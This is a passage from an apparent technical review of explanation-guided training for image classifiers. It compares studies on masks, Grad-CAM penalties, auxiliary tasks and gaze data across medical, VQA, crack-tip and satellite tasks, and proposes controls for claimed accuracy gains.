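On this task, networks with better maps generally also did better on the test. The networks trained on shuffled copies were an exception, because they generalised well even though their maps still highlighted the box, which had never appeared in their training data.

Viviano and colleagues then used real X-rays in two tasks. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two imaging centres. One centre supplied 90% of the sick patients in training and 10% in the test, so recognising the centre was a shortcut that helped in training but hurt in the test. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image. In the second task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. Here the masks were boxes around the diseased areas.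 The table gives the AUC on the test images and the overlap (IoU) between the input gradient map and the mask.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
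| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For hearts, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the AUC, but training on shuffled copies gave the highest AUC, with maps slightly worse than the ordinary network's. For pneumonia, ActDiff had the highest AUC and GradMask the best maps. GradMask's AUC of 0.49 is no better than guessing, but the ordinary network's was only 0.20 because it followed the direction of the X-rays. The increase suggests that GradMask reduced the network's reliance on this shortcut.

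GradMask also improved the maps when there was little to correct. When sick and healthy patients were drawn equally from both centres, the ordinary heart network had an AUC of 0.93. GradMask raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUC only to 0.94.

Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a specific part of the image. The lungs themselves look different from the two directions, for example, so a network could identify the direction using only what is inside the mask. They now doubt that maps can show whether a network has learned a shortcut, but caution that their datasets were small, the shifts extreme and the tasks medical. They also didn't test whether the maps were faithful, so the weak link between maps and generalisation could come from misleading maps as well as from shortcuts inside the masks.

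Ordinary medical images can contain background cues that nobody planted. *Beyond Classification* (2026) tested a transformer trained on breast ultrasound images by showing it either the lesion or its surroundings. The study used a silhouette score to measure how well the network's features separated the classes, with 1 meaning perfectly separated groups and around 0 meaning overlapping ones. The score was 0.75 for whole images, 0.63 for the surroundings alone and 0.25 for the lesions alone. The surroundings therefore contained information about the class, though some of it could have come from the lesion's shape if the hole left by the lesion kept its outline.

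### Maps that move onto the tumour

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, reported a similar separation between where a map points and how faithful it is. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise three kinds of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI images from 233 patients. The explanation loss, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), uses no human masks. It trains the network so that flipping or cropping an image changes its Grad-CAM map in the same way:

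L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ]

To compute s_ij, the program flips or crops the map of image i and measures its similarity to the map of image j after image j's own transformation. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small when the two maps of the same image agree better than maps of different images do. However, the loss doesn't favour the right evidence. A map that highlights the lake can also give a small loss, because the lake flips along with the duck.

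Akter and colleagues used radiologists' outlines of the tumours only to evaluate the maps. They split the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn, so that no patient's images were in both the training and test sets. The table gives the averages. IROF (iterative removal of features) removes whole regions of the image in order of attribution and measures how far the output falls.

| Measure | Ordinary network | With CGC |
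|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Highest-valued pixel lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of attribution in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

CGC moved the maps towards the tumours, but only insertion improved, while deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. The results also differed between tumour types. For meningiomas, insertion got worse, from 0.96 to 0.90, and deletion improved, from 0.69 to 0.41.

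Both networks classified over 94% of the pituitary tumour images correctly, even though the map's highest-valued pixel lay in the tumour in only 7% of cases without CGC and 13% with it. Earlier research found that information outside the tumour can reveal its type in this dataset, partly because of which slices of the brain the images show. The networks might therefore be using the tumour's surroundings. If so, training that moves the map onto the tumour could make the map less faithful.

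Akter and colleagues describe their experiment as a case study, with one dataset, one kind of network, one kind of map and one random seed. They didn't measure whether the maps became more consistent under flips and crops, which is what CGC trains for. The mixed scores show that better overlap with the tumour is not enough to claim an improvement, but they don't show that faithfulness stayed the same, because deletion and insertion areas are hard to compare between networks.

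### Would any mask have worked?

A network might improve after training on masks only because the added loss discourages overfitting. Researchers can check this by training with wrong masks. In earlier work on answering questions about images, networks improved even with random masks, so the human masks couldn't have been the reason for the improvement.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, responded by combining sufficiency, uncertainty, invariance and alignment, an approach that Dembinsky and colleagues later adapted. In their main model, an object detector finds objects in the image, and a second network uses the features of each object to answer the question. They trained this second network on three datasets and tested it on questions with a different distribution from the training questions.

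| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random objects hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random masks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS improved accuracy on all three, and accuracy was lower with random masks than with no masks. This is strong evidence that the network learned something from the content of the masks. VisFIS also trains on altered inputs, so the result doesn't show that aligning the maps was responsible for the improvement. But on CLEVR-XAI, the computer-generated scenes of Arras and colleagues, alignment alone raised accuracy from 36.8% to 41.6%, more than any of the other three objectives did alone.

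Dembinsky and colleagues found much smaller gains from alignment. The inputs may explain some of the difference, because VisFIS assigns one value to each detected object, while Dembinsky's maps cover thousands of pixels. The studies also involved different shortcuts. Ying and colleagues changed the mix of question types between training and test, so their accuracy figures reflect reliance on patterns in the questions more than on image backgrounds.

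In direct tests of the network's behaviour on CLEVR-XAI, accuracy with only the relevant objects visible rose from 48.8% with ordinary training to 76.7% with VisFIS. The network also kept the same answer in 91.7% of cases when irrelevant objects appeared, up from 77.9%. Much of this improvement could come from practice with incomplete images, because hiding random objects during training gave 73.6% and 92.6%.

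The most accurate version did not have the most plausible explanations. The rank correlation between the network's map and the human one was 0.29 with ordinary training, 0.37 with alignment alone and 0.23 with the full method. Ying and colleagues sorted about four million predictions by how faithful their explanations were. Among predictions with the most faithful explanations, about 90% of those with the most plausible explanations were correct, compared with about 12.5% of those with the least plausible. Among predictions with unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. These correlations are what we would expect if a human-like map is a sign of a correct answer only when it describes the network faithfully, although easy questions might also produce both correct answers and plausible maps.

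Their tests of whether a network uses the right objects did not improve predictions of its accuracy on the shifted questions. Accuracy on ordinary test questions alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted ones, and adding the results of the object tests to the prediction gave 0.852.

### Masks from physics, and deliberately wrong ones

In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained a U-Net, a type of CNN, to locate the tip of a crack in a metal sheet from measurements of how points on the sheet's surface move. An ordinary network relied heavily on the path of the crack, where the measurements often contain errors. For a better target, they made their masks from a standard formula for the stress around a crack tip. A program can fit this formula to each sample's measurements, so people don't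 have to draw the masks.

Talies and colleagues trained the network normally for 30 rounds, then added a loss that compares its map from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, with a target. Two targets came from the stress field. One marked every place above a stress threshold equally, and the other faded as the stress decreased. For comparison, they used two misleading targets in the corners of the image, unrelated to the crack. They trained ten networks for each target and ten with no target.

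| Target for the map | Validation loss | Single connected patch in the most different experiment | Faithfulness score before and after (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, threshold | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51, then 0.36 |
| Stress field, fading | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47, then 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47, then 0.59 |
| Two corners, fading | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52, then 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60, then 0.60 |

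With the stress field as the target, the maps became more faithful and the networks more accurate on the validation images. The corner targets moved the maps towards the corners without making the predictions worse, but the maps became less faithful. This is direct evidence that a penalty can move a map to parts of the image the network doesn't depend on. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that future work train with deliberately uninformative masks, and this experiment already does something close to that.

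The results on new data are less clear. The experiment least like the training data had no labels, so Talies and colleagues counted how often the network marked exactly one connected patch as the crack tip, even though that patch could be in the wrong place. The stress field with a threshold did best on this measure. The fading version did worse than no target, although its maps had the best faithfulness score. The accuracy gain from one corner target, from 0.72 to 0.70, also suggests that some of the benefit comes from drawing the network away from the unreliable crack path, regardless of where the map points instead.

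Few image tasks have a formula that identifies the relevant evidence. In a photo of a duck, for example, someone still has to decide whether the surrounding reeds are a shortcut or a legitimate clue.

### Networks with a second task

These experiments tested masks, and there is less evidence about networks that learn a second task, such as predicting attributes. The two outputs of such a network can rely on different features, as in the yellowthroat example, so a correct second output doesn't establish which features the first one uses.

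In *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations* (2025), Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues measured how faithful explanations are for CNNs that perform several tasks. The networks labelled objects in indoor scenes or city streets and, depending on the version, also estimated the distance to each point or the direction each surface faced. The researchers pruned the networks, deleting some of their weights to make them smaller, and tested the Grad-CAM maps for each task with IROF. Grad-CAM normally explains a class, so they divided distances into five ranges and directions into eight groups.

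The maps stayed about as faithful as before pruning until 75% to 90% of the weights were gone, depending on the task and the pruning method. Beyond that, faithfulness usually fell along with performance. But every network in the study, pruned or not, learned several tasks, so the results can't show whether learning more tasks makes maps more or less faithful. The tasks also weren't explanations of one another; the distance to a chair, for example, is not a reason for calling it a chair.

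Hu and colleagues compared single-task and multi-task networks directly in the experiments with pairs of digits, and found that learning both tasks increased reliance on the wrong digit. Their theory suggests that some of this risk remains even when the answers to the two tasks are unrelated, because chance patterns in limited training data can lead a network to give some weight to the other task's features. To reduce this reliance, they divide the trunk into separate modules and train each task to use only modules that help across different parts of the data. This improved performance by an average of 5.5% over five datasets.

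The comparison measures reliance with gradients, which can miss a feature the network relies on, and it doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful. For the bird network, a direct test would be to train the same CNN with and without the attribute branch, then compare the two networks on new backgrounds and in deletion tests.

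## Does joint training improve accuracy?

Researchers often report that training a network on explanations also improves its accuracy. The attribute network EAT beat the ordinary network in all 14 comparisons, and the Attention Branch Network reduced errors on every dataset tested. But the concept bottleneck made bird recognition worse, and human masks lowered Attri-Net's accuracy on all three X-ray datasets. Dembinsky and colleagues note that the reported gains depend on the kind of explanation and the training objective.

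When a jointly trained network is more accurate, it may have learned something from the explanations, or it may have benefited from extra layers, less overfitting, or a lucky training run.

### Related tasks, unrelated tasks and spare capacity

Experiments support Ruder's argument that extra labels can help. *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation* (2020) used weak labels for auxiliary tasks, which are tasks added to help the main one. Most of the methods it compared were significantly more accurate than training on the main task alone.

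*Generalization in multitask deep neural classifiers* (2019) used artificial data to vary how closely the auxiliary task was related to the main one. The benefit grew as the tasks became more related and as the auxiliary data became less noisy. An unrelated task with a clear signal hurt performance on the main task, presumably because the network learned it well and used up the trunk's capacity on it. Even related tasks gave no benefit with only 100 training examples, but they began to help above about 200.

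An auxiliary task might also help just by making it harder for the trunk to overfit, an effect known as regularisation. *Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning* (2018) relied on this idea when it added easy, seemingly unrelated tasks with easy-to-obtain labels to a CNN for road scenes. Some combinations improved the main tasks. *ALOHA* (2019) tested the idea more strictly by training a malware detector with an extra label that was effectively random, computed from a hash of each file. The random label didn't help, which suggests that an auxiliary task must contain relevant information. The road-scene tasks may have been less unrelated than they seemed, since they all described the same pictures.

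In a small trunk, the tasks compete for capacity, and features for the attributes can displace features that the class branch needs. The competition can help if it displaces a shortcut instead. *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) used a simple model with one genuine and one spurious feature, and added an auxiliary task of reconstructing the input from an altered copy. With enough capacity, the model could learn both features, so the auxiliary task didn't stop it from using the spurious one. With restricted capacity, it had to put more weight on the genuine feature to do well on the auxiliary task.

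### When the gradients conflict

Suppose one trunk weight controls the response to ripples on water, and another controls the response to the duck's bill. Strengthening either response improves classification on the training photographs. But the attribute branch mistakes ripples for striped feathers, so a stronger response to ripples makes it worse. With invented numbers, the slopes of the two losses with respect to the ripple weight and the bill weight are

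g_class = (−0.3, −0.1) and g_attr = (0.4, −0.2)

A negative slope means that raising the weight lowers the loss. Both losses therefore favour the bill, but they disagree about the ripples. Cosine similarity measures how far two gradients agree overall:

cos = (g_class · g_attr) / (‖g_class‖ ‖g_attr‖) = −0.10 / √(0.10 × 0.20) = −0.71

It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.

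Each training step changes the weights by −η(g_class + λ g_attr), where η is the step size. For a small step, the class loss changes by about −η(0.10 − 0.10λ) and the attribute loss by about −η(−0.10 + 0.20λ). The table uses η = 0.1.

| λ | Change in ripple weight | Change in bill weight | Change in class loss | Change in attribute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.010 | +0.010 |
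| 0.5 | +0.01 | +0.02 | −0.005 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.01 | +0.03 | 0 | −0.010 |
| 2 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.010 | −0.030 |

Only values of λ between 0.5 and 1 reduce both losses. At λ = 2, the attributes improve quickly while classification gets worse.

*Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) uses cosine similarity to judge auxiliary labels. It argues that useful labels should score between 0 and 1, because labels at −1 work against the main task, labels at 0 don't affect it, and labels at 1 duplicate it. In its CIFAR-100 experiments, the similarity for fixed labels peaked early in training and then dropped sharply, so an auxiliary task that helps at first may later stop helping.

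However, this similarity measures only the effect on the training photographs. At λ = 1 in the example, the class loss doesn't change, but the network responds less to ripples and more to the bill, which should help it recognize a duck on land. These attribute labels work against the main task by the cosine criterion, even though they steer the network away from a shortcut.

Designers usually find λ by trial. When Chen and colleagues varied the weight of their main explanation loss on a transformer, accuracy stayed stable at small and moderate values but clearly dropped at larger ones. Applying the loss too often during training also reduced accuracy. Belém and colleagues warn that careless joint training can make predictions worse, and treat setting the weight as a trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

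### Better maps with the same accuracy

An explanation can also improve with little change in accuracy. In their follow-up study of chest X-rays, Faruqui and Dubey trained four networks without a Grad-CAM penalty and with ten penalty weights from 0.1 to 1. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one. F1 is calculated from the pooled decisions on all 14 abnormalities.

| Network | Share of attribution inside the boxes | F1 |
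|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 (a CNN) | 0.140, then 0.625 | 0.690, then 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052, then 0.551 | 0.617, then 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060, then 0.403 | 0.632, then 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095, then 0.570 | 0.683, then 0.699 |

Most of the change in the CNN's maps occurred at the smallest weight, which raised the share to 0.553. Across the ten weights, each network's F1 varied by only about 0.02 to 0.04.

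The networks may have switched to better evidence even though F1 barely changed, because that evidence may work no better than the old evidence on X-rays from the same collection. Testing on X-rays from another hospital could reveal a difference.

*Divisive Decisions* (2025) did test on data unlike the training data. It used human annotations to train the difference between a network's class activation maps for two classes, and compared this with ordinary training on human saliency. Performance didn't improve on test images similar to the training images. Of the tasks that tested generalisation, only synthetic-face detection improved, from an AUC of 0.602 to 0.651.

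Sometimes a trade-off follows from the training objective. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos, in *Exploring Multi-Task Learning for Explainability*, train a network f together with a linear model g, whose coefficients serve as the explanation. For each example, the loss is

α L_task + (1 − α) (g(x) − f(x))²

The second term pushes the network's outputs towards those of the linear model. In the extreme case, where the two always give the same output, the network can't be more accurate than a linear model. On tables of data, Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos got explanations that matched the network much more closely, with a minimal loss of accuracy. That loss would probably be larger for photographs, because a weighted sum of pixels is a poor way to recognise an object.

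### Crops, land cover and trees

Satellite data gave an unusually direct comparison. Najjar, Alshbib and Dengel (2025), in *Can Multitask Learning Enhance Model Explainability?*, start from datasets that contain other information besides images, such as the crop in each field. Designers normally give such data to the network as extra inputs. Najjar and colleagues instead trained the network to predict some of it, so that users don't have to collect it for new images. They tried this on three tasks:

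- Predicting the yield of corn, soybean and wheat fields in Argentina, from about 3.6 million pixels. The auxiliary outputs were the crop type and properties of the terrain. This network is a transformer.
- Labelling land cover across Europe with U-Nets. The auxiliary outputs were elevation, climate zone, season and weather.
- Identifying 15 genera of trees, with a ResNet18 for the aerial photographs and simpler networks for the satellite images. The auxiliary outputs were nine types of forest stand, three types of foliage, and the trees' age.

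| Main task | No auxiliary output | Best multi-task version | Other multi-task versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop yield, R² | 0.81 | 0.82, with crop type | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Land cover, accuracy | 87.94% | 87.93%, with climate zone | 87.89% to 87.91% |
| Land cover, IoU | 0.388 | 0.381, with weather | 0.373 to 0.380 |
| Tree genus, F1 | 74.3% | 74.3%, with stand type | 70.3% to 72.2% |

Predicting the crop type improved the yield estimates slightly, and the network classified the crop correctly for 99.4% of pixels. The yield estimates improved most for soybeans, where R² rose from 0.45 to 0.52. A network trained on soybeans alone reached 0.64, so mixing the crops had made the soybean estimates less accurate, and predicting the crop type seems to have recovered some of the lost accuracy. Najjar and colleagues suggest that the crop labels led the network to learn features specific to each crop.

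But it is hard to be confident about a gain of 0.01. Giving the network the crop type as an input lowered R² to 0.77, even though a network can in principle ignore an unhelpful input. Design details or chance can evidently change the score by more than 0.01, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The three multi-task versions that did worse also used weather or terrain data.

On land cover, Najjar and colleagues conclude that the auxiliary tasks neither helped nor hurt. The accuracy of 87.89% with all four tasks supports this. But IoU fell in all seven multi-task versions, and it fell further with more tasks, from 0.379 to 0.381 with one auxiliary task to 0.377 with two and 0.373 with four. If this IoU is an average over the classes, as is usual, the auxiliary tasks may have reduced performance on rare kinds of land cover, which hardly affect overall accuracy.

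For trees, the only version that matched the ordinary network was the one that predicted just the stand type. Each genus belongs to a broader type, so the broader labels add little to the genus labels. Age does add information. Giving it to the network as an input raised F1 from 74.3% to 76.9%, but making the network predict it lowered F1 to 71.8%.

Najjar and colleagues set the loss weights by hand. For example, they gave the land-cover task a weight of 9 and each of its four auxiliary tasks a weight of 1. Two automatic weighting methods did no better in initial experiments.

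### Explaining errors with other errors

Najjar and colleagues compare the errors on the two tasks rather than treating the predicted crop type as a reason for the predicted yield. In two soybean fields, the yield error was generally higher for pixels where the network misidentified the crop. On one field's map, the misidentified areas coincided with places where it greatly underestimated the yield. An engineer could infer that the network mistakes soybeans for another crop there and predicts the yield accordingly.

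Land-cover errors tended to coincide with elevation errors along riverbanks and the edges of terrain. Overall, land-cover errors were only weakly related to errors on the auxiliary tasks. The correlation never exceeded 0.23 for any task, so one set of errors accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in the other. When the tree network predicted the wrong genus, that genus usually still belonged to the stand type it had predicted, which suggests that the network had learned part of the hierarchy.

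This kind of explanation describes patterns over many examples and requires the correct answers. It can't be applied to a single new field, because the yield error isn't known yet. A farmer who sees that the model predicted the wrong crop type would have grounds to distrust its yield estimate, but a correct crop type doesn't explain the estimate. Errors in the two outputs can also share a cause, such as cloud over part of the field, without either output depending on the other. Najjar and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no explicit explanations and that they saw the clearest patterns in a limited number of samples.

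### Random cues that worked as well as human ones

The strongest challenge to claimed accuracy gains comes from visual question answering, where a network answers questions about pictures. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a network's gradients to favour the image regions people consider relevant. Both had raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP, a dataset where the usual answers differ between training and test. For example, if most bananas are yellow in training and green in the test, a network that guesses their colour from the question alone will usually be wrong.

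Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with useless cues, using either random scores or human scores inverted so that irrelevant regions ranked highest. The table gives test accuracy averaged over five runs. Without any cues, it was 40.1%.

| Cues in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

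The differences between the kinds of cue were not statistically significant. Any two versions of the same method were both right or both wrong on about 90% or more of the questions, so they seem to have improved in the same way.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and to 75.9% with SCR, which suggests that the networks had partly unlearned the usual answers. Unlearning them helps only when the usual answers change between training and testing. On VQAv2, where they stay the same, both methods lowered validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

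Shrestha and colleagues also replaced the cues with a loss that trains the network to give every possible answer, including the correct one, a score of zero. This loss contains no information about the image. Applying it to just 1% of the training data raised test accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.9%.

The human cues had some effect on the gradients. Compared with the other cues, they increased the share of correct answers for which the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones. But that share was still only 30% for HINT and 20% for SCR, and the increase was not accompanied by better accuracy.

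Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that such tests give human cues little chance to help. These networks receive a list of objects from a detector instead of the picture itself, and the detector often misses or mislabels things. In one of their datasets, only 30% of the training questions came with all the relevant objects. Cues usually mark objects by location, so a cue for a cow may mark a wrongly labelled object in the same place.

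They added the missing objects during training, then also checked that each marked object had the right content. The table gives accuracy on test questions with shifted answers where the detector had found everything relevant. It includes VisFIS, Ying and colleagues' method, which combines several objectives.

| Training | No cues | HINT | SCR | VisFIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects, cues matched by location | 55.9% | 54.8% | 56.1% | 57.6% |
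| Missing objects added, cues matched by location | 62.5% | 63.4% | 63.9% | 66.4% |
| Missing objects added, cues matched by location and content | 62.5% | 64.2% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

The last two rows differ only in the quality of the cues. Better cues added 2.4 points for VisFIS but less than one point for HINT or SCR. So the content of the cues mattered little for HINT and SCR, which Shrestha and colleagues had criticised, and more for VisFIS, which Ying and colleagues had found did worse with random masks. Much of the improvement in the table comes from the better training data, since accuracy rose by 6.6 points even without cues.

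### Controls for a claimed gain

These results suggest five controls for a study that claims explanations made a network more accurate.

| Control | Other cause of the gain that it tests for |
|---|---|
| Use the same labels or masks in another way, such as blanking out backgrounds | The extra information, without any training on an explanation |
| Give both networks the same number of parameters | The added layers |
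| Shuffle the explanations between images | Regularisation from an added loss |
| Train each version from several random starting points (seeds) | Chance |
| Test on data with different backgrounds or from another source | Shortcuts that also work on the ordinary test images |

Shuffling the masks is a stricter test than using random noise, because each mask still has a realistic size and shape. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) shuffled records of where people looked in pictures. A transformer trained on the correct records agreed with human gaze better than one trained on the same records assigned to the wrong pictures. This experiment measured agreement with people, but the same control works for accuracy. For the bird attributes, a researcher could give each species the attribute list of another species. There would be as many labels as before, and a network that recognised the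 species could still predict them, but they would no longer describe the bird. If accuracy still rose, the reasons themselves would not be the cause.

Many studies lack such controls. *From Attribution to Action* compares training with and without external masks and takes the better performance with them as confirmation that explanations are valuable. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the masks' content from the effect of adding a loss.

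Chen and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the explanation loss. They trained each version three times, and their loss adds no parameters to the network. One control blanked out backgrounds, and another used the masks to paste objects onto other images' backgrounds. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-S, where the ResNet-101 results were more favourable to the explanation loss than on Saliency-Bench.

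| Network | No masks | Background removed | Background swapped | Explanation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 73.1% |
| ViT | 79.1% | 76.9% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
| CLIP | 79.1% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 79.8% |

The ResNet's gain of 2.8 points is much larger than the variation between runs, and neither control explains it. The ViT gained only 0.4 points over training without masks, and the explanation loss beat the better control by 2.5 points mainly because the controls made the network worse. For CLIP, both controls did better than the explanation loss. Chen and colleagues tested on ordinary validation images and didn't shuffle the masks, so even the ResNet's gain could partly come from regularisation. In the crack-tip study by Talies and colleagues, a deliberately wrong mask produced part of the gain.

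Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *GazeRIB*, used far more training runs and tested on data from other sources. They recorded where eight radiologists and trainees looked while reading the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times each, and blacked out the regions the reader hadn't looked at. They first trained networks to grade lung disease on these altered X-rays, then froze everything except the final layers and trained those on ordinary X-rays. The gaze data changes only the training images, and the network has no explanation output or explanation loss.

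The experiments used seven kinds of network, each trained from ten seeds. With all eight readers, the average F1 rose by 7.5 points. Four of the five CNNs gained between 10.4 and 14.8 points, and the fifth gained 7.8. One transformer barely changed and the other got worse. With a single reader, the average gain was 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. On X-rays from one outside collection, using several readers improved the AUC by 1.9 to 4.2 points, but on another collection it made no significant difference.

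More readers also meant more training images, from about 700 with one reader to 5,685 with eight. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two effects. None of their 13 training configurations used random or shuffled gaze. A single reader's mask typically left about a fifth of the X-ray visible, and hiding most of an image at random might also reduce overfitting. Training on the same number of X-rays with random regions blacked out would show how much of the gain depends on where the radiologists looked.
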